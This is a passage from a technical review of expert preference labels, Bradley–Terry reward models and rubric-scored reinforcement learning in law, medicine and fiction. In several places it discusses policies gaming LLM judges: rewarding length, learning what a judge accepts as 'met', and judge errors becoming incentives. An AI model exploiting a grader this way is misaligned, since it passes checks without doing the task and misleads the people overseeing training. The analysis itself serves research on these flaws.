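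According to Nagl, German law lets each examiner set their own standards for an exam task, provided they apply them to every script alike. So two examiners can give the same script different grades without either breaking the rules. Grades in the German state exams also vary with the candidate's gender, the origin of their name, and the state where they take the exam. A model trained on past grades could learn these differences along with the law.

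### Votes, crowds and machine-made labels

Developers can avoid some of these costs by collecting judgments that people have already made in public. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gathers 317 million such judgments on 2.8 million texts. The judgments include votes, prizes, editors' selections and official decisions from seven fields, including law and fiction but not medicine.

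But most of the 317 million are of little use for grading a memo or a story. Reactions to news organisations' tweets account for 219 million and votes on jokes for another 76 million, together 93% of the total. The legal material includes 1.3 million decisions by US patent examiners. These examiners are experts, but they decide whether an invention qualifies for a patent, so they can reject a well-written application because the invention is not new.

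The collection is more helpful for fiction. It contains 5.7 million votes on stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum that LitBench also used, about 119,000 magazine selections, and 27,000 award decisions. Editors and prize juries made many of these choices, so public expert labels for creative writing are less scarce than the small benchmarks suggest. These labels are imperfect, since an editor may choose a story partly because the author is famous or the magazine needs something short. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove such influences and also excluded signals like the time of posting.

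They then tested how much of these preferences written criteria could express. Algorithms proposed criteria that might explain the judgments, and a language model or a program applied them to each text. The researchers compared predictions based on these criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and judgments. By their estimate, criteria could express at least 85% of what that model learned about preferences in law, mathematics, coding and journalism, and 61% to 85% in a group of fields that includes creative writing. The remainder may be tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, but the researchers do not claim this. If the estimates are right, better rubrics could replace many preference labels in law but fewer in fiction.

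Hiring people without professional training also saves money. It works best when an expert has already written specific criteria, such as the one about bleeding for the patient on warfarin. People with no medical training cannot be relied on to notice that such a criterion is missing. For literary quality, the very low correlation between poets' and students' ratings of haiku suggests that crowd workers' opinions differ from experts' and are not just noisier.

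One substitute for expert labels is to have a language model write them. Lv and colleagues collected more than 5,000 research questions, each with two reports by AI systems. At least three experts from a group of 16 compared each pair and chose the better report, giving at least 15,000 votes in all. The researchers then trained a model to write a weighted rubric for any question. A language-model judge scored both reports with each new rubric. The rubric earned a reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report scored higher, and −1 if it didn't. Smaller adjustments depended on whether the rubric had the right format and whether another language-model judge considered it coherent and complete.

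The trained model can write rubrics for new questions without further work by experts. Lv and colleagues describe this as turning a recurring cost into a one-time cost. They found that the model's rubrics separated preferred from rejected reports better than generic rubrics did. Much of the cost shifts to computing, since they used 192 graphics processors just to run the judge model.

Rubrics that predict preferences are not necessarily correct. A rubric earns the full +1 for ranking two reports in the right order, even if it does so by rewarding length or includes a false medical claim that neither report mentions. The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree, but their main task was to choose the more useful report overall, on topics ranging from law to health. Lv and colleagues did not directly check every criterion in the generated rubrics. Yang and colleagues call it an open question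 whether machine-made rubrics are as informative as expert ones in professions where even the reference answers are disputed. In the study of pancreatic cancer, models scored almost 18 points higher under AI-generated rubrics than under rubrics that people had checked.

### Public scarcity and total scarcity

The evidence for a shortage of public expert labels is strong. PRBench, PLawBench and LexRubric together contain about 2,000 legal questions with rubrics, compared with 1.45 million mathematics problems. But Badertdinov and colleagues also describe a shortage in their field, because training software agents takes many tasks with working environments and reliable tests. A field can therefore lack good tasks even when a program can check the answers.

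There is much less evidence about the total supply of expert labels. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, but outsiders generally can't see the resulting datasets. Technical reports occasionally mention such purchases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists "proprietary vendor tasks" as a source of candidate software tasks, along with the developers' own pipeline and seven public collections. Public, checkable tasks are relatively easy to find in software, so if developers buy tasks even there, they probably buy expert work in medicine and law too. This example doesn't prove that they do, or indicate how much they buy.

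The datasets that university researchers can download may also be a poor guide to a company's resources. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports automatically building 807,693 software environments from GitHub, about 25 times the number in the main part of SWE-rebench V2, a well-known public set. Physician-written rubrics could not be built automatically in this way.

A large AI company could afford to buy many more expert labels, though few universities could. At LexRubric's average price, 100,000 legal questions with rubrics would cost about $18 million. At three hours each, they would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 lawyers. There is therefore good evidence that expert labels are scarce in public research, but it is unproven that they are scarce for the companies that train the largest models.

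Spending more on labels can pay for rubrics in more areas of law and second opinions on disputed answers, but it can't make courts decide sooner or make readers want the same kind of story. Even with a million verdicts from physicians who graded as HealthBench's did, any two of them would still disagree on more than a fifth of the cases.

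## Training reward models on expert preferences

Experts can't grade every answer that a policy generates during training, so developers use a reward model to predict which answers the experts would prefer. When two experts choose different answers, the reward model's score has to reflect both choices. How accurate the reward model can become depends on why the experts disagreed.

### From choices to scores

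Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a positive strength s. Answer A beats answer B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), as if A held s_A tickets in a raffle and B held s_B. If we write each strength as e^r and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A), the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

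Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Nobody can observe these scores, so training infers them from the experts' choices. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number instead of a word. It scores both answers, and the formula converts the scores into the probability of the choice the expert made. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(expert's choice) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the preferred memo 2 points above the other, but 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes add the most.

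If many experts judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A, the sum is smallest when the predicted probability that an expert prefers A equals p. A's lead is then log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. If 70 out of 100 lawyers prefer memo A, its lead is about 0.85.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities, so the scores, like the comparisons they come from, provide no fixed standard.

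### Readers who want opposite things

Suppose 60% of readers like comic stories and 40% like sentimental ones. They read three stories about the lighthouse keeper, one comic, one sentimental and one a mixture. Comic readers always rank them comic, mixed, sentimental, and the other readers always rank them in reverse. If every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry fits them like this:

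| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Comic and mixed | 60% | 57% |
| Mixed and sentimental | 60% | 57% |
| Comic and sentimental | 60% | 63% |

The comic story scores about 0.27, the mixed one 0 and the sentimental one −0.27. The fit is wrong for every pair because the differences between scores on a single line add up. If comic leads mixed and mixed leads sentimental, comic must lead sentimental by more than either of those margins, but the actual share who preferred the leading story is 60% in all three pairs.

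Training a policy on these scores creates a larger problem, because the policy will learn to write comic stories for everyone, and 40% of readers will get the story they like least. Collecting a million more votes from the same population would not change the scores.

A single 60 to 40 vote between the comic and sentimental stories can't show that there are two groups either, because nearly indifferent readers could produce the same result. Bradley–Terry scores the comic story 0.41 higher in both cases.

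### Does agreement between experts set a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues, who trained a model to write rubrics for research reports, had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three did so on 57.8% of the pairs. Random choices would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.428. The 71.4% agreement rate is fairly typical for preference data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier figures of 73% for answers to general instructions and 76% for summaries.

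The trained model's rubrics matched the experts' choice on 65.68% of the test pairs, compared with 60.80% for rubrics by GPT-5 and 48.78% for a generic rubric. The test set had only about 570 pairs, so each figure could easily be off by four percentage points. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. On this view, their model is already close to the limit, and most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

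The 71.4% in this argument measures agreement between two individual experts, but each test label is a majority vote of at least three. A majority is easier to match than an individual, as with the attorneys who graded answers for Legal Research Bench, so a model could match the labels more than 71.4% of the time.

To see how much more, suppose that one report in every pair is really better and that each expert independently picks the wrong one with the same probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

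(1 − e)² + e² = 0.714

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.428, so e is about 0.173. The majority of three experts is then right with probability:

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)² ≈ 0.92

A perfect model, which always picks the better report, would therefore match the majority on 92% of the pairs.

Now suppose instead that the experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If c is the share of clear pairs:

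c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.714, so c ≈ 0.43

A perfect model gets all the clear pairs right. On the other pairs, the majority vote is as random as a single vote, so the model matches it half the time. This gives a limit of 71.4%, as Lv and colleagues claim.

| | Same error rate on every pair | Clear pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| All three experts agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
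| Perfect model matches one expert | 83% | 71.4% |
| Perfect model matches the majority of three | 92% | 71.4% |
| Five experts split 5–0 | 39% | 46% |
| Five experts split 4–1 | 41% | 18% |
| Five experts split 3–2 | 20% | 36% |

Three votes per pair can't distinguish these cases. The only possible results are 3–0 and 2–1, so the votes measure only the share of unanimous pairs, which would be the same in both cases. Five votes per pair would distinguish them easily. Lv and colleagues could collect two more votes on 300 of their pairs, which would take around 125 hours at the 10 to 15 minutes per pair that they recommend.

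Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs would also produce 71.4% agreement between two experts. For example, if experts choose at random on 30% of the pairs and err 11% of the time on the rest, the ceiling is 83%. As long as the experts vote independently, every mixture that fits the agreement rate puts the ceiling between 71.4% and 92%, so the model may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. Its score of 65.68% covers nearly three quarters of the distance from chance to a ceiling of 71.4%, but only 37% of the distance to a ceiling of 92%.

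The true ceiling is probably well inside this range. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept the two best reports for each question, which should produce many near ties, and labeling errors tend to be more common on close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychological research to simulate human labels that are more likely to be correct when the difference in quality is larger. Agreement also varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law, so the error rate can't be uniform. But that variation alone would hardly lower the ceiling, because if errors were uniform within each topic, a perfect model would still match the majority on about 89% of the arts pairs and 94% of the legal ones.

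The 65.68% comes from a model that writes a rubric, which an LLM judge then applies to both reports. The rubric may omit what the experts cared about, or the judge may misread a report, so ambiguous pairs may not explain most of the errors. Comparing the errors on unanimous and divided pairs would help show how much ambiguity matters, because a model limited mainly by ambiguity should rarely fail when all three experts agree.

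### How many extra labels noise requires

If errors are spread evenly, more labels can make up for them. Suppose that a report which answers every part of the question is truly the better one in 60% of pairs. With an error rate of 17.3%, experts choose it only 56.5% of the time:

0.6 × 0.827 + 0.4 × 0.173 ≈ 0.565

The visible advantage over 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5. The number of labels needed to detect a small advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by:

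1 / (1 − 2e)² = 1 / 0.428 ≈ 2.3

A developer would need about 2,300 noisy labels to learn as much as from 1,000 perfect ones. This approximation applies to weak signals, but most features of a good report are probably weak signals on their own.

Taking the majority of three expert votes per pair reduces the label error rate to 8%, so about 1,400 pairs are enough. But that takes 4,200 votes, compared with 2,300 when each pair gets one vote. For training, it is therefore often better to ask one expert about a new pair than to ask three about the same pair, provided that new pairs are easy to produce. A test set needs repeated votes, because otherwise evaluators can't tell whether the model or the label is wrong when the two disagree.

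Reward models also seem to tolerate random labelling errors well in practice. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs in several datasets, which did not significantly affect the accuracy of reward models of different sizes. Random flips at this rate weaken a preference without reversing it. If 90% of experts prefer memo A, flipping 30% of the labels lowers its recorded share to 66%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, memo A's reward lead shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, but it still ranks first. Errors that always favour the same kind of answer, such as the longer one, don't cancel out in this way.

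### Scientists judging ideas about their own papers

In a study of scientists, a model matched an individual's choices more often than another person did, though the comparison is loose. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The papers' authors each rated up to five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

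The researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairwise preferences and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them. They compared the first hypothesis with the second, the second with the third, and so on. When they also included pairs whose order followed from the others, accuracy rose to about 90% on the training pairs but fell below 60% on new pairs, so the model had mostly memorised the answers.

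They also added a margin to the Bradley–Terry formula. If one scientist rated two hypotheses 8 and 3, and another rated two hypotheses 6 and 5, training required a larger gap between the reward model's scores for the first pair. The margin captures how strongly each scientist preferred one hypothesis, which an ordinary preference label does not record.

In biology, models trained for a single field reached 69% accuracy on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. In social science, they reached 64%, 62% and 67%. Three leading existing reward models were close to chance, at 47% to 55%. LLM judges also did badly when they rated each hypothesis separately, partly because they often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same score. When asked which of the two was better, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research model reached 59% to 61%, which narrows the advantage of training considerably. However,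 Bao and colleagues found that reordering the hypotheses or rewording the question changed the judges' answers.

Bao and colleagues compare these results with a human agreement rate of 61%, which comes from peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to academic conferences. They took pairs of papers from the same conference, ranked each pair using the score from one reviewer of each paper, and checked whether the scores from a different reviewer of each paper gave the same order.

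Most of the trained models beat 61%, but the field-specific models for chemistry and medicine, which had less training data, reached only 48% and 60% on feasibility. The human figure of 61% also comes from a different task, in which conference reviewers judged whole papers. Two papers usually had different reviewers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse their order. Two people who read both papers would probably agree more often, and Bao and colleagues describe 61% as a floor.

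The researchers included the scientist's own ideas in the prompt, which gave the models an advantage over reviewers. Only one scientist rated each pair, so the study can't show how often a colleague would have made the same choices.

The models' accuracy is not suspicious, because a model can match an expert more often than two experts match each other. In the earlier example with uniform errors, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but a perfect model matched a single expert 83% of the time because only the expert made mistakes. By the same arithmetic, if two people agree 61% of the time, a model could match one of them up to 73% of the time.

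A model that beats a human ceiling doesn't necessarily have better judgment than people. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a paper on emotion labelling, treats such a result as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the model's score and the ceiling were measured using different procedures. It also recommends estimating the ceiling from one group of annotators and testing the model against another, because a ceiling calculated from the test labels also fits their random errors.

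### Preferences made by LLM judges

Some developers use a language model's labels instead of expert votes. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made LegalRewardBench this way in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. The benchmark is for training and testing reward models on whether they favour legal answers that stay within the sources provided, and favour declining to answer when those sources are insufficient.

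They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a passage that supports it. For each question they made six sets of passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine others, and three omitted both the supporting passage and closely related sections. Four language models answered every question from each set, giving 2,400 answers.

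A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each answer attempted the question or declined it. It also labelled whether each attempt was supported by the passages, correct, and complete. A fixed rule then turned these labels into preferences:

- If the supporting passage was missing, declining beat attempting.
- If the passage was present, attempting beat declining.
- If both answers attempted a question whose passage was present, the better-supported one won, then the correct one, then the complete one.

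The rule produced 1,220 preferences from 3,600 comparisons and discarded the rest as ties.

These labels work best for teaching a model when to decline to answer. The researchers removed the supporting passage themselves, so the judge only had to recognise whether the model had declined. This is almost a verifiable task, and four judge models agreed 99.9% of the time.

The labels contain much less information about legal quality. Of the 156 test pairs, 138 depend on whether an answer attempted or declined the question, four on correctness and two on completeness. A reward model could therefore score 88% on the test without being able to distinguish correct legal answers from incorrect ones. The test pairs also come from only about ten questions, so they provide less evidence than 156 independent pairs would.

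When the supporting passage is present, the rule also ranks a wrong answer above an honest statement that the sources are insufficient, because it places attempting above declining before correctness is taken into account. By the judge's labels, roughly a fifth of the attempts in this situation were unsupported, wrong or incomplete. Most supervising lawyers would probably prefer an associate who admits to not finding the answer over one who misstates the law.

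The four judges agreed reasonably well on correctness (kappa 0.77) but much less on whether an answer was supported (0.38). When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the preferences from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same direction and 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge therefore makes little difference to the preferences, but the labels could still be wrong, since all four judges could misread a legal exception in the same way. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that no legal expert checked the labels. The expert-written reference answers limit some errors, but they can't be used to decide which of two correct and complete memos a client should receive. The rule treats such pairs as ties, so a reward model learns nothing from them.

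*RMB* (2024) had two language models compare each pair of answers ten times and measured how consistently they chose the same one. Human annotators agreed more on pairs where the models were more consistent. Developers could therefore use repeated judgments to find close pairs and send those to experts, though this wouldn't catch pairs where the models are consistent but wrong.

### Length and other shortcuts

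A reward model learns any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not that feature is the reason for them. In the raw Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues collected, the longer story won 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes, with which story was longer as its only input, would score the longer story 0.62 higher, even if the extra words were padding.

Length was an even stronger clue in LegalRewardBench. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens, and the attempted answers they were compared with averaged around 100. To remove this clue, Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to resemble the preferred ones in length and structure. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a language model's own probabilities instead of to a separate score. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original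 legal pairs raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on the rewritten pairs raised it to 81.8%.

Some of that gain may come from a new shortcut, because the test pairs had gone through the same rewriting and the model could have learned to recognise how the rewritten refusals were phrased. Results on other tests are more convincing. The same model improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about American housing law after training on the rewritten pairs and a general-purpose dataset. Before training, it had answered "yes" to almost every question. On 117 bar exam questions, it improved only from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be chance.

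Lv and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts when collecting expert preferences. They told the experts not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations, randomised the order of the reports and hid which system had written them. They also resampled any pair that an expert had judged in under three minutes. These precautions are sensible, but the experts may not have followed the instructions. A simple test would be to check how often they preferred the longer report.

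A reward model can also learn shortcuts from experts' rating habits. Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more likely to be true and less novel. Because the reward model also saw the scientist's ideas, it could have predicted many ratings from similarity alone. If it did, using it to choose research directions would favour ideas that scientists already have.

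### Keeping the disagreement

Majority voting discards the difference between a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote. If two of three editors prefer a story, the majority label records only that it won, and training keeps increasing its reward lead over the other story. Training on all three votes instead gives the story a target probability of 2/3, which corresponds to a lead of 0.69. This adds no cost because the developer has already paid for the extra votes.

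Three votes are a crude measure of how divided experts are. If experts are equally likely to prefer either answer in a pair, all three agree a quarter of the time. If one answer is clearly better and each expert has a 17% error rate, they split two to one 43% of the time.

Keeping every annotator's vote may not be enough, either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that even reward models trained on every annotator's label scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they largely agreed. One likely reason is that a reward model has to predict from the text which pairs will divide people. Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting disagreement among physicians.

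Asking experts how strongly they prefer an answer provides more information than asking only which one they prefer. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia, annotators choose an answer and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether the strength of some annotators' preferences helped predict which answer another annotator would choose, and the results supported using such ratings. But a preference rated 3 isn't necessarily three times as strong as one rated 1. A high rating could also mean that the answers differ a lot or that this kind of question is easy to judge. Lv and colleagues also collected optional confidence ratings, but used them only to find pairs that needed new votes.

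Scoring qualities separately can resolve some disagreements. One editor may prefer a story for its originality while another prefers its rival for the prose, and a single overall label hides these reasons. Bao and colleagues trained one model to give separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, with little overall loss of accuracy. In medicine, a model trained only on novelty predicted the more feasible hypothesis just 41% of the time, which suggests that scientists often considered the more novel idea harder to test.

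When people disagree about what they want from the same quality, researchers need to know who made each judgment. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) collected preferences about AI-generated graphic designs from two groups of five professional designers. Everyone in a group judged the same designs, so researchers can check whether the same designers repeatedly agree with each other. Zhu and colleagues point out that similar levels of disagreement can come from random ratings, a weak shared preference, or subgroups with consistent but incompatible tastes. They ruled out purely random ratings on all nine qualities, though agreement was only moderate. Shared preference was roughly twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony.

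With enough votes from identified readers, a developer could train separate reward models for readers who prefer comic stories and those who prefer sentimental ones, or give one model information about the reader, as Bao and colleagues did with scientists' own ideas. The policy could then write each reader a different story. This requires many more labels, because votes from one group are weak evidence of what the other prefers. The developer also needs a way to tell which kind of reader is asking.

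Even if a reward model correctly gives two divisive stories nearly equal scores, training with GRPO may still strongly favor one over the other. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so in a group of two, the stories get advantages of +1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 5. This rescaling discards the size of the gap, which was the reward model's only indication that readers disagreed. A developer can skip dividing by the standard deviation or ignore pairs with very small gaps, but the policy then learns less from real differences that happen to be small.

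## Reinforcement learning on rubric scores, and how models exploit them

A developer who has rubrics can use an LLM judge's scores as the reward instead of a preference-trained reward model. No expert then has to read the answers, which makes the method cheap but also means that people may not notice when the policy learns to score well with bad answers.

### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the patient on warfarin, and the judge grades them on the invented rubric, which awards up to 24 points. As fractions of 24, the four scores average 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.21. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that reply more or less likely.

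| Reply | Criteria met | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bleeding warning, safer painkiller, signs of bleeding, past ulcers | 24 | 1.00 | +1.57 |
| 2 | Bleeding warning, safer painkiller | 16 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | Safer painkiller, signs of bleeding, past ulcers | 14 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| 4 | Bleeding warning | 10 | 0.42 | −1.18 |

The algorithm makes the wording of reply 1 more likely and that of replies 3 and 4 less likely. Reply 2 is decent but isn't reinforced, because only a score's distance from the average counts. As Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, all the words in a reply share one advantage. The sound warning in reply 4 therefore becomes less likely along with the rest of the reply. Over many prompts this should mostly cancel out, since warnings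 appear more often in replies that score well. Some developers instead grade intermediate reasoning steps, using what Chen and colleagues call process-level rubrics in their survey.

Reply 3 omits the warning that the two drugs are dangerous together, yet it outranks reply 4, which includes it. If the policy had generated only these two replies, reply 3 would have had an advantage of +1 and reply 4 an advantage of −1, and training would have taught the policy to omit the warning.

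Developers usually limit how much one training step can change the policy. Some also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output drifts from the original model's.

### When every answer scores the same

If all four replies had scored 0.67, the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Such ties are common with pass-or-fail rewards. If each answer passes with probability p, a group of G answers all pass or all fail with probability:

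p^G + (1 − p)^G

When reinforcement learning scores answers as pass or fail and compares those given to the same prompt, a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. With eight independent answers that each have a 10% chance of passing, this happens 43% of the time. The policy therefore gets the least feedback on the prompts where it fails most often.

A rubric reduces the problem because it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, tested this on a model that rewrites questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked an LLM judge's scores against the experts' grades. They then trained the model on the judge's score combined with an automatic measure of whether the search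 found the answer. Scores differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and the trained model found up to 6% more of the relevant passages in its top three results.

This method needs little expert labeling, since a hundred graded examples supported a whole training run. But the researchers trained and tested on general-knowledge questions with known answers, and a search query is much simpler than a medical reply. Four criteria may be enough to describe a good query but are unlikely to suffice for a legal memo.

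### Separate verdicts or one overall score

A program can add up the judge's separate verdicts, as in the table above. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The missing warning in reply 3 can then decide the rating, which would require extreme weights in a sum. However, the developer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria, so errors are harder to trace.

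Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, compared the two methods in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early demonstration from July 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, graded them.

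Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, it beat training on plain 1–10 ratings by up to a relative 31%. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. The researchers also trained a model on about 20,000 science prompts, and it scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test than a model trained on plain ratings. That gain is smaller but harder to attribute to the judge's preferences, because the test has an answer key.

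### Who should write the rubrics?

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics. They trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain ratings | 23.9% |
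| Ratings by a judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, without references | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, from references | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The reference therefore accounts for much of the benefit. Machine-written rubrics reduce the need for experts less than the last row suggests, because someone still has to supply a good answer for every prompt.

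The difference between physicians' rubrics and the best machine-written ones is too small to mean much. In another comparison by the same researchers, apparently similar machine-written rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, so details of the setup can matter more than who wrote the rubrics. The disadvantage of writing rubrics without references is also uncertain, because GPT-4o's rubrics written that way led to a score of 34.2%, almost as high as with physicians' rubrics.

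Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfall criteria did not help because a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. Badly worded criteria may also have contributed. Their formula adds points when the judge marks a pitfall criterion as met, so the criterion has to describe avoiding the fault. But one of their published examples begins "Does not mention the risks", and a judge that read this literally would add points for the omission.

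GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench tests. The models trained on plain ratings had the same judge, but their training didn't reward them for meeting rubric criteria, which is what the test measures. Some of the advantage of rubric training may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts as "met". Grading the test answers with an independent judge could have shown how much.

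### References that experts dispute

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is a cautious 150, and the rubric lists "about 150" as an essential criterion. Physicians disagree about how much bicarbonate to give such patients, or whether to give any, so a reply that argues well for a different dose could lose credit.

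Taking criteria from a single reference answer does more harm in training than in an exam. Suppose the reference memo on the non-compete clause concludes that the layoff frees the engineer. An exam candidate who argues the opposite loses some points, but a policy in training gradually stops making that argument, even for clients who need it. For the lighthouse story, criteria taken from one good story would teach the policy to repeat that story's choices.

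The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues don't show whether rubrics written from references work in these cases, because they cover medicine and science and don't separate disputed references from settled ones. A developer could write criteria from several references that reach different conclusions, then score each answer only on the criteria that fit the answer's conclusion. Experts would still have to decide which conclusions are defensible.

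### Criteria that three models agree on

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make machine-written rubrics depend less on which model writes them. Three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a medical prompt, and a fourth removed those with errors and grouped the rest by meaning. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it. Each prompt's rubric had at most ten specific criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

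The judge then marked each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward was the average of these marks, with a penalty for excessive length. If one reply gets two criteria right and makes a false statement about a third, while another gets one right and omits the other two, yes-or-no marking scores them 2/3 and 1/3, but three-way marking gives both 1/3. Three-way marking is fairer, although one correct statement still fully offsets one false one.

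When all eight answers to a prompt had the same reward, a judge compared them in four pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If it chose the same answer both times, that answer got an advantage of +1 and the other got −1.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,166 prompts and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. GPT-4.1, which had not graded the answers in training, judged the test answers.

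| Version | HealthBench-Hard | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one model | 23.6–26.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Plus correct, missing and wrong marks | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| Plus comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The final score is more than six times the original and higher than the HealthBench-Hard scores of the three models that proposed the criteria, the best of which got 37.7. This doesn't mean that the small model knows more medicine. On MedXpertQA, a medical test with fixed answers, it scored 17.0, while the larger model that got 37.7 on HealthBench-Hard scored 45.1. Its average over five tests with fixed answers rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. Training apparently taught it to include what graders look for, using knowledge it mostly had already. This can help patients, since asking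 about ulcers is useful even if the model already knew that they matter.

The last column shows scores on a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The final version did markedly worse than the untrained model, which suggests that the training can have side effects. The sharp drop to about 45 and the partial recovery are hard to interpret because the researchers trained each version only once.

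Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, rated the three-model criteria as more clinically relevant than criteria from one model. They didn't rate the trained model's replies, so this doesn't show that physicians would prefer them. Requiring agreement probably also removes good criteria that only one model produced, such as the possibility that the patient's knee pain comes from bleeding into the joint.

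### Training for stories and greetings

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used criteria to choose between texts instead of giving each an absolute score. Their reward model writes criteria for the request, such as suspense for a thriller or warmth for a greeting card, then compares two texts and picks the better one. The researchers trained it on LitBench's Reddit votes and about 6,000 preferences between Chinese greetings.

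During training, the policy generates six texts for each prompt. Each text is compared with another from the same group and receives 2 points for a win or −2 for a loss. A long text loses 5 points if it has no outline, and a short one loses 5 if it has one. Texts of unsuitable length incur further penalties.

The penalty for structure outweighs the result of the quality comparison. A short poem with an outline gets −3 even if it wins its comparison, while a losing poem without an outline gets −2. The reward directly trained the model to tell when a task needs planning, although Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent. The rise in the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.5% to 91.4% is therefore unsurprising.

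On WritingBench, a test of mostly practical writing, the same model's score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. Its score for literature and art rose from 73.7 to 80.8, and for politics and law from 77.6 to 83.1. Another language model gave these scores. LLM judges are poor at predicting which stories people prefer, so the gains are weak evidence that readers would prefer the new texts, and even weaker evidence that a lawyer could use the legal ones.

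### Judge errors become incentives
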